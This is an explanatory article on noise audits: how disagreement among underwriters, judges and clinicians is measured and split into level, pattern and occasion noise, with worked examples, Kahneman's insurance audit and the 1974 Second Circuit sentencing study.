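# Noise Audits of Underwriters, Judges and Clinicians, and What They Imply for Expert Grading of AI Work

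## What a noise audit measures

A noise audit measures how much professionals' answers differ when many of them judge the same cases, each working alone. They might be underwriters pricing an insurance policy, judges choosing a sentence or doctors reading a scan. These professionals are supposed to be interchangeable, because a customer gets whichever underwriter is free and a defendant gets whichever judge the court assigns. If the answer depends heavily on who is assigned, the system has a defect, and nobody can see it by looking at a single case. The same concern applies to experts who grade work, including reports and analyses produced by AI systems.

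Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, told Frueh (2022) in a magazine interview that the term "noise audit" grew out of an experiment at an insurance company, where underwriters differed about five times as much as their executives had guessed. Kahneman and several co-authors wrote about noise audits in a 2016 article, and the term spread with the 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, which he wrote with the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

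The method is decades old. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) compared the sentences that federal judges in one US region gave the same defendants on paper. Medical researchers have long run similar studies under labels such as "inter-rater reliability". In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) gathered 14 studies that showed noise in doctors' decisions and found that none discussed the concept directly.

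### Why the cases have to be identical

Courts and hospitals already keep records of thousands of decisions, but a special study is still needed because differences in those records may reflect the cases rather than the people deciding them. If one judge's sentences average six years and a colleague's average four, the first judge may be harsher or may have had worse crimes to deal with. According to Partridge and Eldridge, every earlier study of sentencing disparity had this problem, because each one compared different judges in different cases. The problem remains in bigger datasets. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from a research group that collects US court records, covers 873 judges and 301,326 defendants, and compares each judge's median prison sentence with those of colleagues in the same courthouse. This removes some differences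 between caseloads, but it can't guarantee that two judges saw equally serious crimes.

One way round this is to adjust for the recorded features of each case, such as the offence and the defendant's criminal history, and treat the remaining variation as disagreement between judges. But Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, point out that this variation also includes measurement error and the effects of every relevant fact that nobody recorded. The University of Cambridge, in an article on a doctoral student's sentencing research, likewise points out that no two real cases are identical, and that even advanced statistical models cannot distinguish a subtle feature of a case from genuine noise.

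Random assignment works better because, over a long run, it should give each judge about equally serious cases. Many US courthouses assign cases this way, so a persistent gap between two judges' average sentences must come from the judges. Hofer and colleagues used this method, but it only reveals differences in average severity. Two judges who disagree completely about which defendants deserve prison can still have the same average, and the method would then miss their disagreement. Hofer and colleagues therefore call differences in averages the "tip of the iceberg".

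When everyone gets the same file, any difference in their answers has to come from the people or from the moment at which they answered. But a written case is less realistic than a real sentencing, where the judge holds a hearing and sees a live defendant. The written case may contain much less information, and whoever picks the cases may pick ones that provoke disagreement. Hofer and colleagues conclude that such simulations are powerful evidence *that* judges differ but a poor guide to *how much* they differ in court. That seems right, and it applies to underwriters and doctors as well.

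### Noise, bias and error

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, in one direction. Sibony explained the difference with a bathroom scale in WBUR's *How To Cut Through The 'Noise' That Hinders Human Judgment* (2021). A scale that on average shows a pound less than the true weight is biased. A scale that shows three different numbers when the same person steps on it three times in a row is noisy. (It can of course be both.)

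"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice or the mental shortcuts that psychologists call cognitive biases. A prejudice that every judge shares produces statistical bias by pushing the average in one direction, while a prejudice that only some judges hold also produces noise by driving their answers apart.

The two combine in a simple equation, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give in an introduction to the subject for cancer doctors:

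mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left-hand side is the average squared distance between the judgments and the right answer. On the right, noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, so noise² is their variance, the average squared distance from their own mean. The equation holds because each error is the average error plus that judgment's deviation from the mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because deviations from a mean always add up to zero.

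Suppose three judges sentence the same defendant to 2, 4 and 6 years, and the right sentence is 3. The errors are −1, 1 and 3, their squares are 1, 1 and 9, and the mean squared error is 11/3, or 3.67. The average sentence is 4, so the bias is 1 year. The variance around that average is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The squared bias plus the variance is 1 + 2.67 = 3.67, which equals the mean squared error.

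Now suppose that the right sentence was really 5 years. The bias flips to −1, but the noise is still 2.67 when squared, because nothing in that calculation used the right answer. This is what makes noise audits practical. Hardly anyone knows the correct premium for an unusual risk or the correct sentence for a fraud, but as Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an audit can do without the correct answer because only the variability matters. (Whether every difference between professionals deserves to be called error is a separate and more contentious question.)

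A noise audit also cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If all three judges had said 9 years, the audit would find no noise, even though they would all be badly wrong. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* notes that *Noise* itself makes this point, since it says that noise implies some error but that a lack of noise does not rule error out. Measuring bias requires the right answer, or a good substitute for it.

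The equation also gives both kinds of error equal weight. Slides on the National Academies website show two sets of estimates, one with a bias of 3.16 and no noise, the other with no bias and noise of 3.16. The mean squared error is 10 in both. So noise does harm even when the high and low sentences cancel out in the average, because each defendant serves an individual sentence. Still, the equal weight follows from the decision to square the errors, which counts one four-year mistake as heavily as sixteen one-year mistakes, and treats a sentence that is too long the same as one that is too short by the same amount. Someone who thinks wrongful severity is worse than wrongful leniency would want a different formula.

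### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*System noise* is all the variation between professionals who judge the same case. It has two parts. *Level noise* arises because some professionals are more severe on average than others. *Pattern noise* arises because professionals also differ in which cases they treat severely or generously. As with bias and noise, the squares add up, which Wahid and colleagues write as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

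An invented example with three judges and three cases shows how the split works. The sentences are in years.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge B | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Judge C | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Case average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

System noise is calculated from the variance within each column. In Case 1 the sentences lie −2, 0 and 2 years from the case average, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. In Case 2 they lie −2, −2 and 4 years away, which gives (4 + 4 + 16)/3 = 8.00. In Case 3 they lie −2, 2 and 0 years away, which gives 2.67 again. The average of the three variances, (2.67 + 8.00 + 2.67)/3 = 4.44, is the square of system noise. Differences *between* the columns are rightly excluded, because Case 3 may well be a worse crime than Case 1.

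Level noise is calculated from the judges' averages in the right-hand column. These are 4, 6 and 8, and the overall average is 6, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67.

Calculating pattern noise starts with the sentences each judge would have given if judges differed only in general severity. Judge A is 2 years below the overall average, so A would have given 2 years less than each case average, or 2, 4 and 6. Those are A's actual sentences, so A contributes nothing to pattern noise. Judge B is exactly average and would have given 4, 6 and 8, but gave 4, 4 and 10, which leaves differences of 0, −2 and 2. Judge C is 2 years above average and would have given 6, 8 and 10, but gave 6, 10 and 8, which leaves differences of 0, 2 and −2. The average of the nine squared differences is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1.78.

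And 2.67 + 1.78 comes to 4.44, allowing for rounding. To get back to years, take square roots: system noise is 2.11 years, level noise 1.63 and pattern noise 1.33. (The last two do not add up to the first. Only the squares do.)

Judge B would look typical in a comparison of average sentences from court records, yet B gives the defendant in Case 2 a sentence 2 years below the average for that case and the defendant in Case 3 a sentence 2 years above it. Random assignment of real cases would never reveal this pattern.

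These figures describe only the nine sentences. If the three judges and three cases are samples from a larger court, the calculation understates the disagreement, because averages over so few numbers absorb some of it. The standard correction for small samples leaves level noise squared at 2.67 but raises pattern noise squared from 1.78 to 4.00, making pattern noise the larger part. In a real audit with dozens of people, the correction for the number of people is slight, but many audits use only a handful of cases, which makes the split between level and pattern noise somewhat unreliable.

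Brian Forst and Charles Wellford split disagreement in this way before *Noise* did. Their 1981 analysis, described by Hofer and colleagues, separated a "primary judge effect" (general toughness or leniency) from an "interaction effect" (disagreement about particular types of case). *Noise* calls these level noise and pattern noise.

Newer papers sometimes use the newer names for different quantities. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) compute level noise as above, but one of their two formulas for pattern noise uses the spread of the *case* averages. As they acknowledge, that number is above zero even when everybody agrees perfectly. In the example, it would be 1.63 years and would measure differences between crimes.

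*Occasion noise* is variation in one professional's judgments of the same case at different times, because of tiredness, mood, time pressure or anything else irrelevant to the case. Measuring it requires giving the same person the same case twice, preferably far enough apart that they forget their first answer. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey by Rutkow and colleagues that asked surgeons about the same situations more than once. Fewer than 10% of the responses reversed in only 2 of the 19 test cases, and between 20% and 29% reversed in 8 cases.

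Most audits have a single round, so they can't separate this variation out. If Judge B gave 10 years in Case 3 because of a bad night's sleep, the calculation above still counts the effect as pattern noise, along with B's settled opinions. Partridge and Eldridge explicitly left variation within one judge out of their definition of disparity, but it was presumably in their data, since each judge answered on a particular day.

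### Four ways to put a number on disagreement

Standard deviations in years or dollars are awkward to compare across professions, so audits usually report something else.

The *relative difference* is the gap between two judgments of a case divided by their average. Kahneman described applying it to the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters when he recounted the insurance experiment in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). For Judges A and B in Case 1, it is (4 − 2)/3 = 67%. An audit repeats this calculation for every pair of people and reports a typical value. The three judges above form nine pairs across the three cases, with relative differences ranging from 0 to 100% and a median of 50%. The measure is easy to explain to an executive, but it does not distinguish level noise from pattern noise.

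*Percent agreement* suits judgments that fall into categories, such as cancer or no cancer. If a sentence of five years or more counts as "long", Judges A and C agree in one case out of three, or 33%. Judges A and B agree in all three, or 100%, even though one gives 6 years and the other 10 in Case 3, so the choice of categories can hide large differences. A published percentage may instead be the share of people on the majority side, as when Dlugos and colleagues report that more than 90% of Rutkow's surgeons agreed in only 5 of the 19 test cases. The chance that two people agree is lower. If a yes-or-no question splits a group 60 to 40, two members picked at random agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

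*Kappa* corrects for the fact that people will often agree by luck. It is agreement on categories corrected for the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappas from studies with very different rates of disease are hard to compare directly. Suppose two doctors each find disease in 10 of 100 patients and give the same answer for 90. Two doctors who assigned their 10 diagnoses at random would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of patients, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each doctor had found disease in half of the patients, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

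The *intraclass correlation*, which is used for scores, is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. In the three-judge example, the case averages are 4, 6 and 8, with a variance of 2.67, and system noise squared is 4.44, so the intraclass correlation is 2.67/(2.67 + 4.44) = 0.38. (Statistical software would apply the small-sample correction and give 0.29.) Some versions of the measure leave out level noise because a consistently harsh grader still puts the cases in the right order. That is reasonable when only the ranking matters, but not when the score itself matters, as with a prison sentence.

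The intraclass correlation depends on the cases as well as on the people. If the disagreements in the table stay the same but the case averages are spread out to 4, 14 and 24 years, the variance of those averages becomes 66.67 and the intraclass correlation rises to 0.94, although each defendant's sentence still depends just as much on which judge hears the case. A high value can mean that the graders agree closely, or just that the organisers mixed very easy cases with very hard ones.

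### How an audit runs

*Noise* includes a procedure for organisations to audit themselves, which The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises. The organisation first puts together a small team: experts in the relevant judgments, a project manager, and a senior sponsor who is accountable for the quality of those judgments. The experts then write the cases. This is the most important step, because participants and managers will dismiss the results if the cases don't resemble real work. Each case should have a precise answer, such as a dollar figure or a term in years.

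Before anyone sees a case, the team shows the materials to the sponsors, invites objections, and asks them to commit to accepting the findings. It can also ask them how much disagreement they expect between two professionals, and how much they would accept. Their guesses are likely to be poor, since daily work gives them little evidence of disagreement. As Sibony told WBUR, a judge never hears what sentence another judge would have given the same defendant. Getting the sponsors' estimates in advance makes it harder for a manager to decide afterwards that the results were about what everyone expected.

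The participants then work through all the cases separately and at the same time. If they conferred, their answers would converge and the audit would understate the organisation's noise. The recommended procedure is to tell participants that the exercise is a "decision making study" and promise that nobody will publish individual answers. Afterwards they fill in a questionnaire about which facts mattered most to them in each case.

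Once the answers are in, the team calculates the system noise, splits it into level noise and pattern noise, and compares the total with the sponsors' estimate. The questionnaires help explain the pattern noise in particular. If half of the underwriters treated a client's past claims as decisive and the other half barely looked at them, the firm can write a rule about how much weight to give past claims.

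## An insurance company's audit of its underwriters and claims adjusters

The study that gave noise audits their name took place at a large insurance company. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* dates it to 2015. Kahneman was advising the company through The Greatest Good, a small consulting firm in which he and the economist Steven Levitt were partners. He told Levitt on the podcast People I (Mostly) Admire that the question had come up of whether the company's underwriters all worked the same way. An underwriter decides whether to insure a customer and at what premium. Kahneman said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company assigned underwriters to cases more or less at random.

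### What the company did and found

The company's own staff wrote the cases. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman said the cases involved insuring financial firms against fraud. Specialists price these expensive policies, but the cases were of a kind the specialists saw every day. Each underwriter read the material and set a premium in dollars. The company also audited its claims adjusters, who decide how much a claim is worth.

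Insurance Thought Leadership puts the number of underwriters at 48. Kahneman said "50 people" in 2018 and "several dozen" in 2021, which both look rounded, so 48 is probably right. His descriptions of the audit leave out how many cases each person judged. This matters because a result from two or three cases could depend a lot on which cases the staff happened to write.

Kahneman also asked the company's executives to guess the relative difference between the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters. They typically said about 10%. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of *Noise* in strategy+business, reports that the median relative difference was 55% among the underwriters and 43% among the adjusters.

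Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of one underwriter quoting $9,500 and another $16,700. The $7,200 gap is 55% of their $13,100 average. That is the median difference, so half of all pairs were at least that far apart, although the article presents this pair as one of the more extreme results. If the executives had been right, when one underwriter quoted $9,500, another would typically have quoted about $10,500.

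The same article describes the 55% as the distance between the high and low prices, which makes the disagreement sound smaller than it was. The 55% is the median difference between pairs of underwriters. If all 48 underwriters priced a case, they formed 48 × 47/2 = 1,128 pairs, and the gap between the highest and lowest premiums must have been a good deal wider than the median.

If two adjusters' valuations of a claim average $20,000, a relative difference of 43% means they are $8,600 apart. One adjuster might value the claim at $15,700 and the other at $24,300.

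Executives elsewhere made the same 10% guess. *Noise* surveyed 828 senior executives in various industries about how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and strategy+business gives the median answer as 10%. It's doubtful, though, that this was much of a forecast. Few executives have ever had to think about the relative difference between the judgments of two random employees, and 10% is a round number that people use to mean "a bit". Kahneman described it to Levitt as the amount of noise that seems tolerable to everybody, which is not quite the same as the amount they predict. The claim that noise was "five times" what executives expected is therefore less reliable than the 55% figure itself.

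The audit doesn't show that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" as assessors of risk, as Kahneman said in 2018. Suppose the right premium is about $13,000 for one risk and about $130,000 for another. Two underwriters could differ by 55% on each and still agree completely about which risk is worse, and roughly by how much. Testing whether the underwriters could tell good risks from bad ones would require something like the intraclass correlation, because the relative difference leaves out the differences between cases.

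### Why high and low quotes do not cancel

When quotes are noisy, an insurer can't count on overpriced policies to make up for underpriced ones, because customers can go elsewhere. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman explained that a quote that is too high will probably lose the business to a competitor, while one that is too low gives up revenue and may not cover the claims.

To see how this works with the two quotes above, suppose two customers present identical risks. Each will cost the insurer an average of $12,000 in claims and expenses (an invented figure), and the right premium is $13,100. If the insurer charges both customers the right premium, it expects to make $2,200. If it instead quotes one customer $16,700 and the other $9,500, the average quote is still $13,100, and the insurer would still expect to make $2,200 if both signed. But suppose the customer with the high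 quote finds a better price elsewhere. The insurer then keeps only the customer who pays $9,500, and expects to lose $2,500.

How much this noise costs the company depends on what competitors charge. If their underwriters are just as noisy, a customer who gets a high quote may get another high quote elsewhere and decide to stay. Kahneman thought this was probably what protected the company, and that a noisy insurer would lose a lot of money very quickly if its competitors were noise-free.

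The argument is a little different for claims adjusters, since a claimant can't take the claim to another insurer. Kahneman told Levitt that an adjuster who sets the figure too high will pay too much, and that one who sets it too low will very likely provoke a lawsuit. The errors therefore cancel for the company only to the extent that claimants accept low offers, and they don't cancel for the claimants.

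Levitt thought insurance a better example than criminal sentencing because an insurer loses money on errors in both directions. He compared sentencing with a shop that randomly rounds a customer's change up or down to the nearest dollar. A regular customer would lose nothing over time and might not mind.

The estimates of the total cost are much weaker than the argument. The book, as strategy+business quotes it, reports that one senior executive put the yearly cost of noise in underwriting in the hundreds of millions of dollars, counting both lost business and underpriced contracts. On Levitt's podcast, Levitt recalled that the company valued the consultants' work at something like $2 billion, and Kahneman then said noise was probably costing the company over a billion dollars a year. On Hidden Brain, the cost was given as "within the billions". Some of these figures may cover the adjusters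 as well as the underwriters, but nobody explained why they differ.

The estimates of what noise cost the company are best treated as opinions. Kahneman said he asked people there what it would cost to set a premium too high or too low, and they worked out a total from their answers. None of these accounts includes a proper calculation, which would need to show how many customers leave at each price and what the remaining contracts eventually cost in claims. Kahneman and Levitt also had reason to remember the project fondly. Levitt called it the one case in six or seven years of consulting that led to "massive change" at a client. Kahneman said only that the company implemented some ideas, and neither mentioned a repeat audit that would show whether the noise went down.

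### How far to trust the 55%

Kahneman and his colleagues appear to have published only a few summary percentages from the insurer's audit, not the case texts, the individual premiums or the spread for each case. The percentages don't agree well. In 2018 Kahneman gave about 50% for the underwriters, close to the book's 55%, but "like 58 percent" for the claims adjusters, compared with the book's 43%.

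The 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman and three colleagues reports another set of figures, which Collins summarises in *Noise*, a blog post that predates the book of that name. The article covers ten decisions in two financial services organisations. Noise averaged 48% over six decisions in organisation A (range 34% to 62%) and 60% over four decisions in organisation B (range 46% to 70%). The measure was again the relative difference, but averaged over all pairs of people, whereas the book reports the median pair. The average is usually somewhat higher than the median here because a few pairs with very large gaps pull it up.

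This suggests that the numbers could be reconciled if the two "organisations" were really the insurer's two units, with the underwriters as B (an average of 60% and a median of 55%) and the adjusters as A (an average of 48% and a median of 43%). Kahneman's 50% and 58% in 2018 would then be the two averages, which he remembered roughly and attached to the wrong units. But this is guesswork, and the article may describe two separate companies. Either way, the lowest of the ten figures is 34%, more than three times what executives expected.

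Chance is also unlikely to explain the result. If all 48 underwriters priced a case and their premiums roughly followed a bell curve, the sampling error in the measured spread would be about 20% either way. A measured 55% could then plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 66%, but not 10%.

The cases themselves are a bigger worry. The company's staff wrote them, which Kahneman believed was why the company accepted the results. People who work in the business are likely to write realistic cases, but a written case may still leave out facts an underwriter would normally get by asking the customer or a colleague. Each underwriter may then assume something different, and nobody outside the company can judge how much of the 55% arose this way without the texts of the cases.

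An outsider also cannot split the 55% into level noise and pattern noise. The split matters to the company because it could correct an underwriter who consistently sets high premiums with a simple adjustment, but disagreement about which risks are dangerous needs shared rules or training. In the 2016 article, according to Collins, experienced people did not seem to be less noisy than inexperienced ones, so the company could not expect noise to fall as its staff gained experience.

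### Other evidence on underwriters

Pui and Feddersen write in *So, You Think You Can Underwrite?* that behavioural researchers have studied the judgment of doctors and traders in detail but have paid much less attention to underwriters. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Kahneman's audit in 2025 or 2026, or a study that gives the same cases to underwriters and language models. The independent evidence comes from studies with different aims.

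*Dating Death* (Xu, 2019) compared four American firms that estimate how long people will live. Their clients trade in "life settlements", in which an investor buys a life insurance policy from the person it covers, takes over the premiums and collects the payout when that person dies. A policy is worth more when the person's life expectancy is shorter. Xu had records of 3,236 sales between 2011 and 2016, and in 2,172 of them at least two of the firms had assessed the same person.

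The two largest firms, ITM and AVS, both assessed 1,759 of these people. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.83, so they mostly agreed about who would live longer. But ITM's estimates were shorter by 12.7 months on average, about 16% of a typical estimate of around 78 months. The average gap per person, ignoring direction, must be at least that large, because ITM sometimes gave the longer estimate and those cases partly offset the others in the 12.7-month figure. AVS and a smaller firm, Fasano, differed by only 1.1 months on average over 311 people, with a correlation of 0.91.

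Part of the 12.7 months probably comes from how brokers sell policies. They earn more when an estimate is short, and Xu found signs that they cherry-pick. The sales records alone would make ITM look like the more pessimistic firm, but its estimates were longer on average in data Xu obtained from two investors who had ordered estimates from both firms themselves, for 584 and 552 policies. ITM averaged 85.1 months against 79.3 for AVS in one portfolio, and 129.6 against 125.0 in the other.

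In all three sets of data, compared with AVS, ITM gave relatively long estimates for men and for healthy people, and relatively short ones for women and for people in poor health. This resembles pattern noise, except that the differences are between firms rather than individuals.

The comparison with Kahneman's audit is limited because Xu's firms are competitors with their own methods and mortality tables, and ITM relies mostly on an algorithm while the others review files by hand. An algorithm gives the same estimate every time for the same file, but estimates can still differ between firms and change when a firm revises its method. When ITM revised its method in January 2013, its estimates became 19% longer on average, a bigger shift than the average gap between ITM and AVS. Xu lacked the dates of death needed to say which firm was more accurate. Historically, though, the firms' estimates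 had been too short, a shared error that comparing the firms could not reveal.

*An Examination of the Effectiveness of a Training Programme* (Maistry, 2019) tested whether training can make underwriters more accurate and more consistent. Maistry, an actuary and underwriter, interviewed underwriters with different amounts of experience and turned experts' reasoning about cases into "scripts", a technique borrowed from medical education. The interviews also helped produce a set of simple rules for choosing risks. Some of the 109 professionals and 111 students in the study received the combined training, while the others were in control groups. All of them took underwriting tests before and after.

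Maistry reports that the training improved the quality and consistency of decisions relative to the control groups. Because the control groups took the same tests, practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The result fits Kahneman's description of the insurer's remedies, which were meant to get people to think about a case in the same way without having to fill in forms. But half of Maistry's participants were students, and everyone worked on test cases, so the experiment is better evidence that people can learn a shared method than that an insurer's noise would fall by any particular amount.

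## Fifty federal judges sentence the same defendants: the Second Circuit study of 1974

In 1974 the United States had no federal sentencing guidelines, and a federal judge could give a convicted bank robber anything from probation to 20 years in prison. The judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, decided to measure how much a sentence depended on which judge imposed it. A committee of judges, lawyers and probation officers planned the experiment, and Partridge and Eldridge ran it at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. All 43 of the circuit's active judges took part, along with seven senior (semi-retired) judges.

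### Thirty defendants on paper

Beginning in March 1974, the judges received five presentence reports a week for six weeks. A presentence report is the file in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender's history for the sentencing judge. No judge received the file of a defendant they had actually sentenced, so about half of the judges got slightly fewer than 30. Each judge would normally impose about 30 sentences in half a year, yet they returned 1,442 answers from 1,465 mailings.

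The first 20 files were real files from the circuit, with names, places and dates changed. Partridge and Eldridge picked 20 types of crime, mostly common ones, and asked chief probation officers for files that would not strike a judge as unusual. This eases the worry that the organisers chose cases to provoke disagreement. But the files were not a random sample, so the results can't show how often the judges would disagree across all the circuit's cases. Each of the last ten files had two versions, to test whether particular facts caused disagreement.

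Sentences that mix prison, probation and fines have no common unit, so Partridge and Eldridge ranked them by severity. They ranked any prison term above any term of probation, even one month in prison above five years of probation. Longer prison terms ranked above shorter ones. If two prison terms were equal, the sentence with more supervised probation ranked higher. If probation was also equal, the sentence with the larger fine ranked higher.

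The ranking excluded 37 of the 972 answers to the first 20 cases because they were ambiguous or unlawful, and another 34 because the judge wanted more information before sentencing. That left between 39 and 49 sentences per case.

### How far apart the sentences were

These six cases show the range of results.

| Case | Defendant and offence | Most severe | Median | Most lenient | Judges choosing prison |
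|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Union official, extortionate lending and tax offences | 20 years, $65,000 fine | 10 years, $50,000 fine | 3 years | 45 of 45 |
| 2 | Man in his early twenties, bank robbery | 18 years, $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years | 48 of 48 |
| 6 | Business owner, false tax returns | 3 years, $5,000 fine | 1 year, $5,000 fine | 3 months, $5,000 fine | 48 of 48 |
| 12 | Man with over 40 convictions, unregistered firearm | 1 year | 1 month, then 11 months' probation | 6 months' probation | 23 of 44 |
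| 13 | Butcher with no convictions, counterfeit money | 18 months | 5 years' probation | 2 years' probation | 23 of 48 |
| 16 | Young woman with no record, bank embezzlement | Up to 4 years under a youth sentencing law | 3 years' probation | 2 years' unsupervised probation | 4 of 42 |

The wide ranges reflect disagreement among many judges, not one or two outliers. In Case 1, 13 judges gave 15 years or more and eight gave five years or less. In Case 2, 12 judges gave 15 years or more and seven gave five years.

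In 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison, and in the other four they all chose prison. The 16 include cases like the young embezzler's, where 38 of 42 judges agreed on probation. Partridge and Eldridge therefore also compared the sixth most severe sentence with the sixth most lenient, which leaves out roughly the top and bottom eighth. By that measure, the judges still disagreed about prison in 12 cases. Two judges picked at random would agree about half the time on whether to imprison the butcher with the counterfeit money.

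Partridge and Eldridge published every judge's sentence, so the relative difference, the measure from the insurance audit, can be applied to the four cases in which every judge chose prison. Ignoring fines and probation, the median relative difference between two judges' prison terms is 40% in Case 1, 40% in Case 2, 33% in Case 3 (a heroin sale) and 67% in Case 6. These figures are similar to the insurer's 55% and 43%. The measure is not useful for the other 16 cases, because the relative difference between some prison and none is always 200%, whether the prison term is a month or a decade.

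Parole reduced some of these differences in sentence length. Prisoners could usually apply for it after a third of their term, and some sentences allowed it earlier. In Case 1, the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the time to the earliest parole date ranged from one year to six years and eight months. Parole could not reduce the disagreement over whether to imprison someone at all.

### Few judges were always harsh or always lenient

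Partridge and Eldridge tested whether the sentences differed because some judges are tough and others lenient. They took the 13 cases with at least 45 ranked sentences and ranked the judges in each case from 1 for the harshest to 50 for the most lenient. They filled in the few missing ranks from the judge's average. A judge who was always in the middle would have an average rank of 25.5.

Of the 50 judges, 29 had an average rank within three points of the middle. Yet 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in at least one other. One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and only one was consistently lenient, so removing all three would have left most of the disagreement in place. By a rough estimate, differences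 between the judges' average ranks account for less than a fifth of the variance in ranks, so level noise is much the smaller part of system noise here.

It is less clear why a judge was harsh in one case and lenient in the next. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity* describes some judges in the study as lenient with drug traffickers and hard on white-collar offenders, and others as the reverse. Partridge and Eldridge had looked for groups of judges who were severe in the same cases and lenient in the same cases, but had found none by the time they published.

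Individual judges can seem to fit the Commission's description in some cases but not in others. The judge listed as number 49 was the second most lenient with the heroin seller in Case 3 and gave the business owner with the false tax returns the maximum sentence. But the same judge ranked 43rd out of 50 for severity in a securities fraud case, and so was not consistently hard on white-collar crime.

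Partridge and Eldridge thought that each judge could probably have given a rational and consistent explanation of all 13 sentences. The data are consistent with that, but some of the movement up and down the ranks may instead be occasion noise, which they set aside and could not have measured because no judge received the same file twice.

### Real cases with several judges

Recent research on court records supports part of this picture. Many economists measure the effects of prison by comparing defendants randomly assigned to strict judges with those randomly assigned to lenient ones. The method traditionally assumes "monotonicity", meaning that a judge who is stricter than a colleague overall is never the more lenient of the two in any particular case. Checking this directly requires several judges' decisions on the same case, which studies of this kind typically lack, according to *Leniency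 Designs* (2025).

Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges*, avoided the problem by studying courts where a panel of judges votes on each case. The assumption failed in 35% of cases in a São Paulo appeal court, 49% in Brazil's Superior Court and 42% in the US Supreme Court. These percentages cover only cases in which the judges disagreed, according to *Are strict judges always strict?*, BI Norwegian Business School's summary of the research.

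Those numbers make judges look more erratic than they are, because a case counts as a failure if even one pair of judges swaps its usual order. The nine Supreme Court justices form 36 pairs, and in the cases that failed, an average of only 3.3 pairs were out of order. Other results in the same research point to a larger role for general severity. In São Paulo, the fourth and fifth judges to vote disagreed in 557 cases, and the one who was usually more lenient took the tougher side in only about 12% of them. The panel member who was usually strictest was more lenient than the one who was usually most lenient in 4.3% of the São Paulo cases and 1.1% of the Supreme Court cases.

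So a judge's reputation seems to predict more in these courts than it did in the Second Circuit experiment. This may be because Sigstad's data record only whether a judge voted for or against the prosecution. Two judges who vote to uphold a conviction look identical in such data, even if they would have chosen very different sentences.

In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) used the decisions of second-round judges in Canadian refugee appeals to estimate how consistent the first-round judges were. Judges who approved the same share of claimants still disagreed on 13% of them.

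### Experience and discussion as remedies

If inexperience causes disagreement, judges should agree more the longer they serve. Partridge and Eldridge compared, case by case, the 32 judges who had started by August 1968 with the 18 who had started in July 1971 or later. They found a statistically significant difference in one case out of 20, which is what chance alone would produce.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with so few judges the test would usually miss any difference smaller than about 40 percentage points. The most extreme sentences are better evidence. The longer-serving judges made up 64% of the judges, and they gave at least half of the harshest sentences in all 20 cases and at least half of the most lenient ones in 14. Experience might have narrowed the gaps a little, but it clearly left large ones, as it also seems to have done in the financial firms that Kahneman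 and his colleagues studied.

Discussion did not seem to produce a common approach either. In the Eastern District of New York, judges had to consult two colleagues in a "sentencing council" before passing sentence. The ten judges from that district who took part in the experiment had all attended these meetings for at least two years. Working alone, they gave the bank robber in Case 2 sentences ranging from 5 to 15 years. They gave a man who had entered the country illegally after an earlier deportation anything from unsupervised probation to three years in prison.

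Eastern District judges who had regularly discussed sentences with their colleagues in councils still disagreed widely when they sentenced alone. There is no record of how far apart they were before the councils began, so the meetings may have helped somewhat. A council probably brings sentences closer together in the case it is discussing, but the experiment did not test this.

Votes in the São Paulo court suggest how this can happen. In its ordinary three-judge appeals, the judges vote in a fixed order, and any two of them disagreed in only 0.6% of cases. Sigstad used the judges' records as first voters to calculate that two judges should disagree in at least 7%. When the first voter was ten percentage points stricter, the second voter became 7.6 points more likely to side with the prosecution, while the second voter had little influence on the first. The later voters were apparently going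 along with the first one, perhaps because they disliked dissenting. Colleagues who defer to each other like this will agree on individual cases without coming to think alike.

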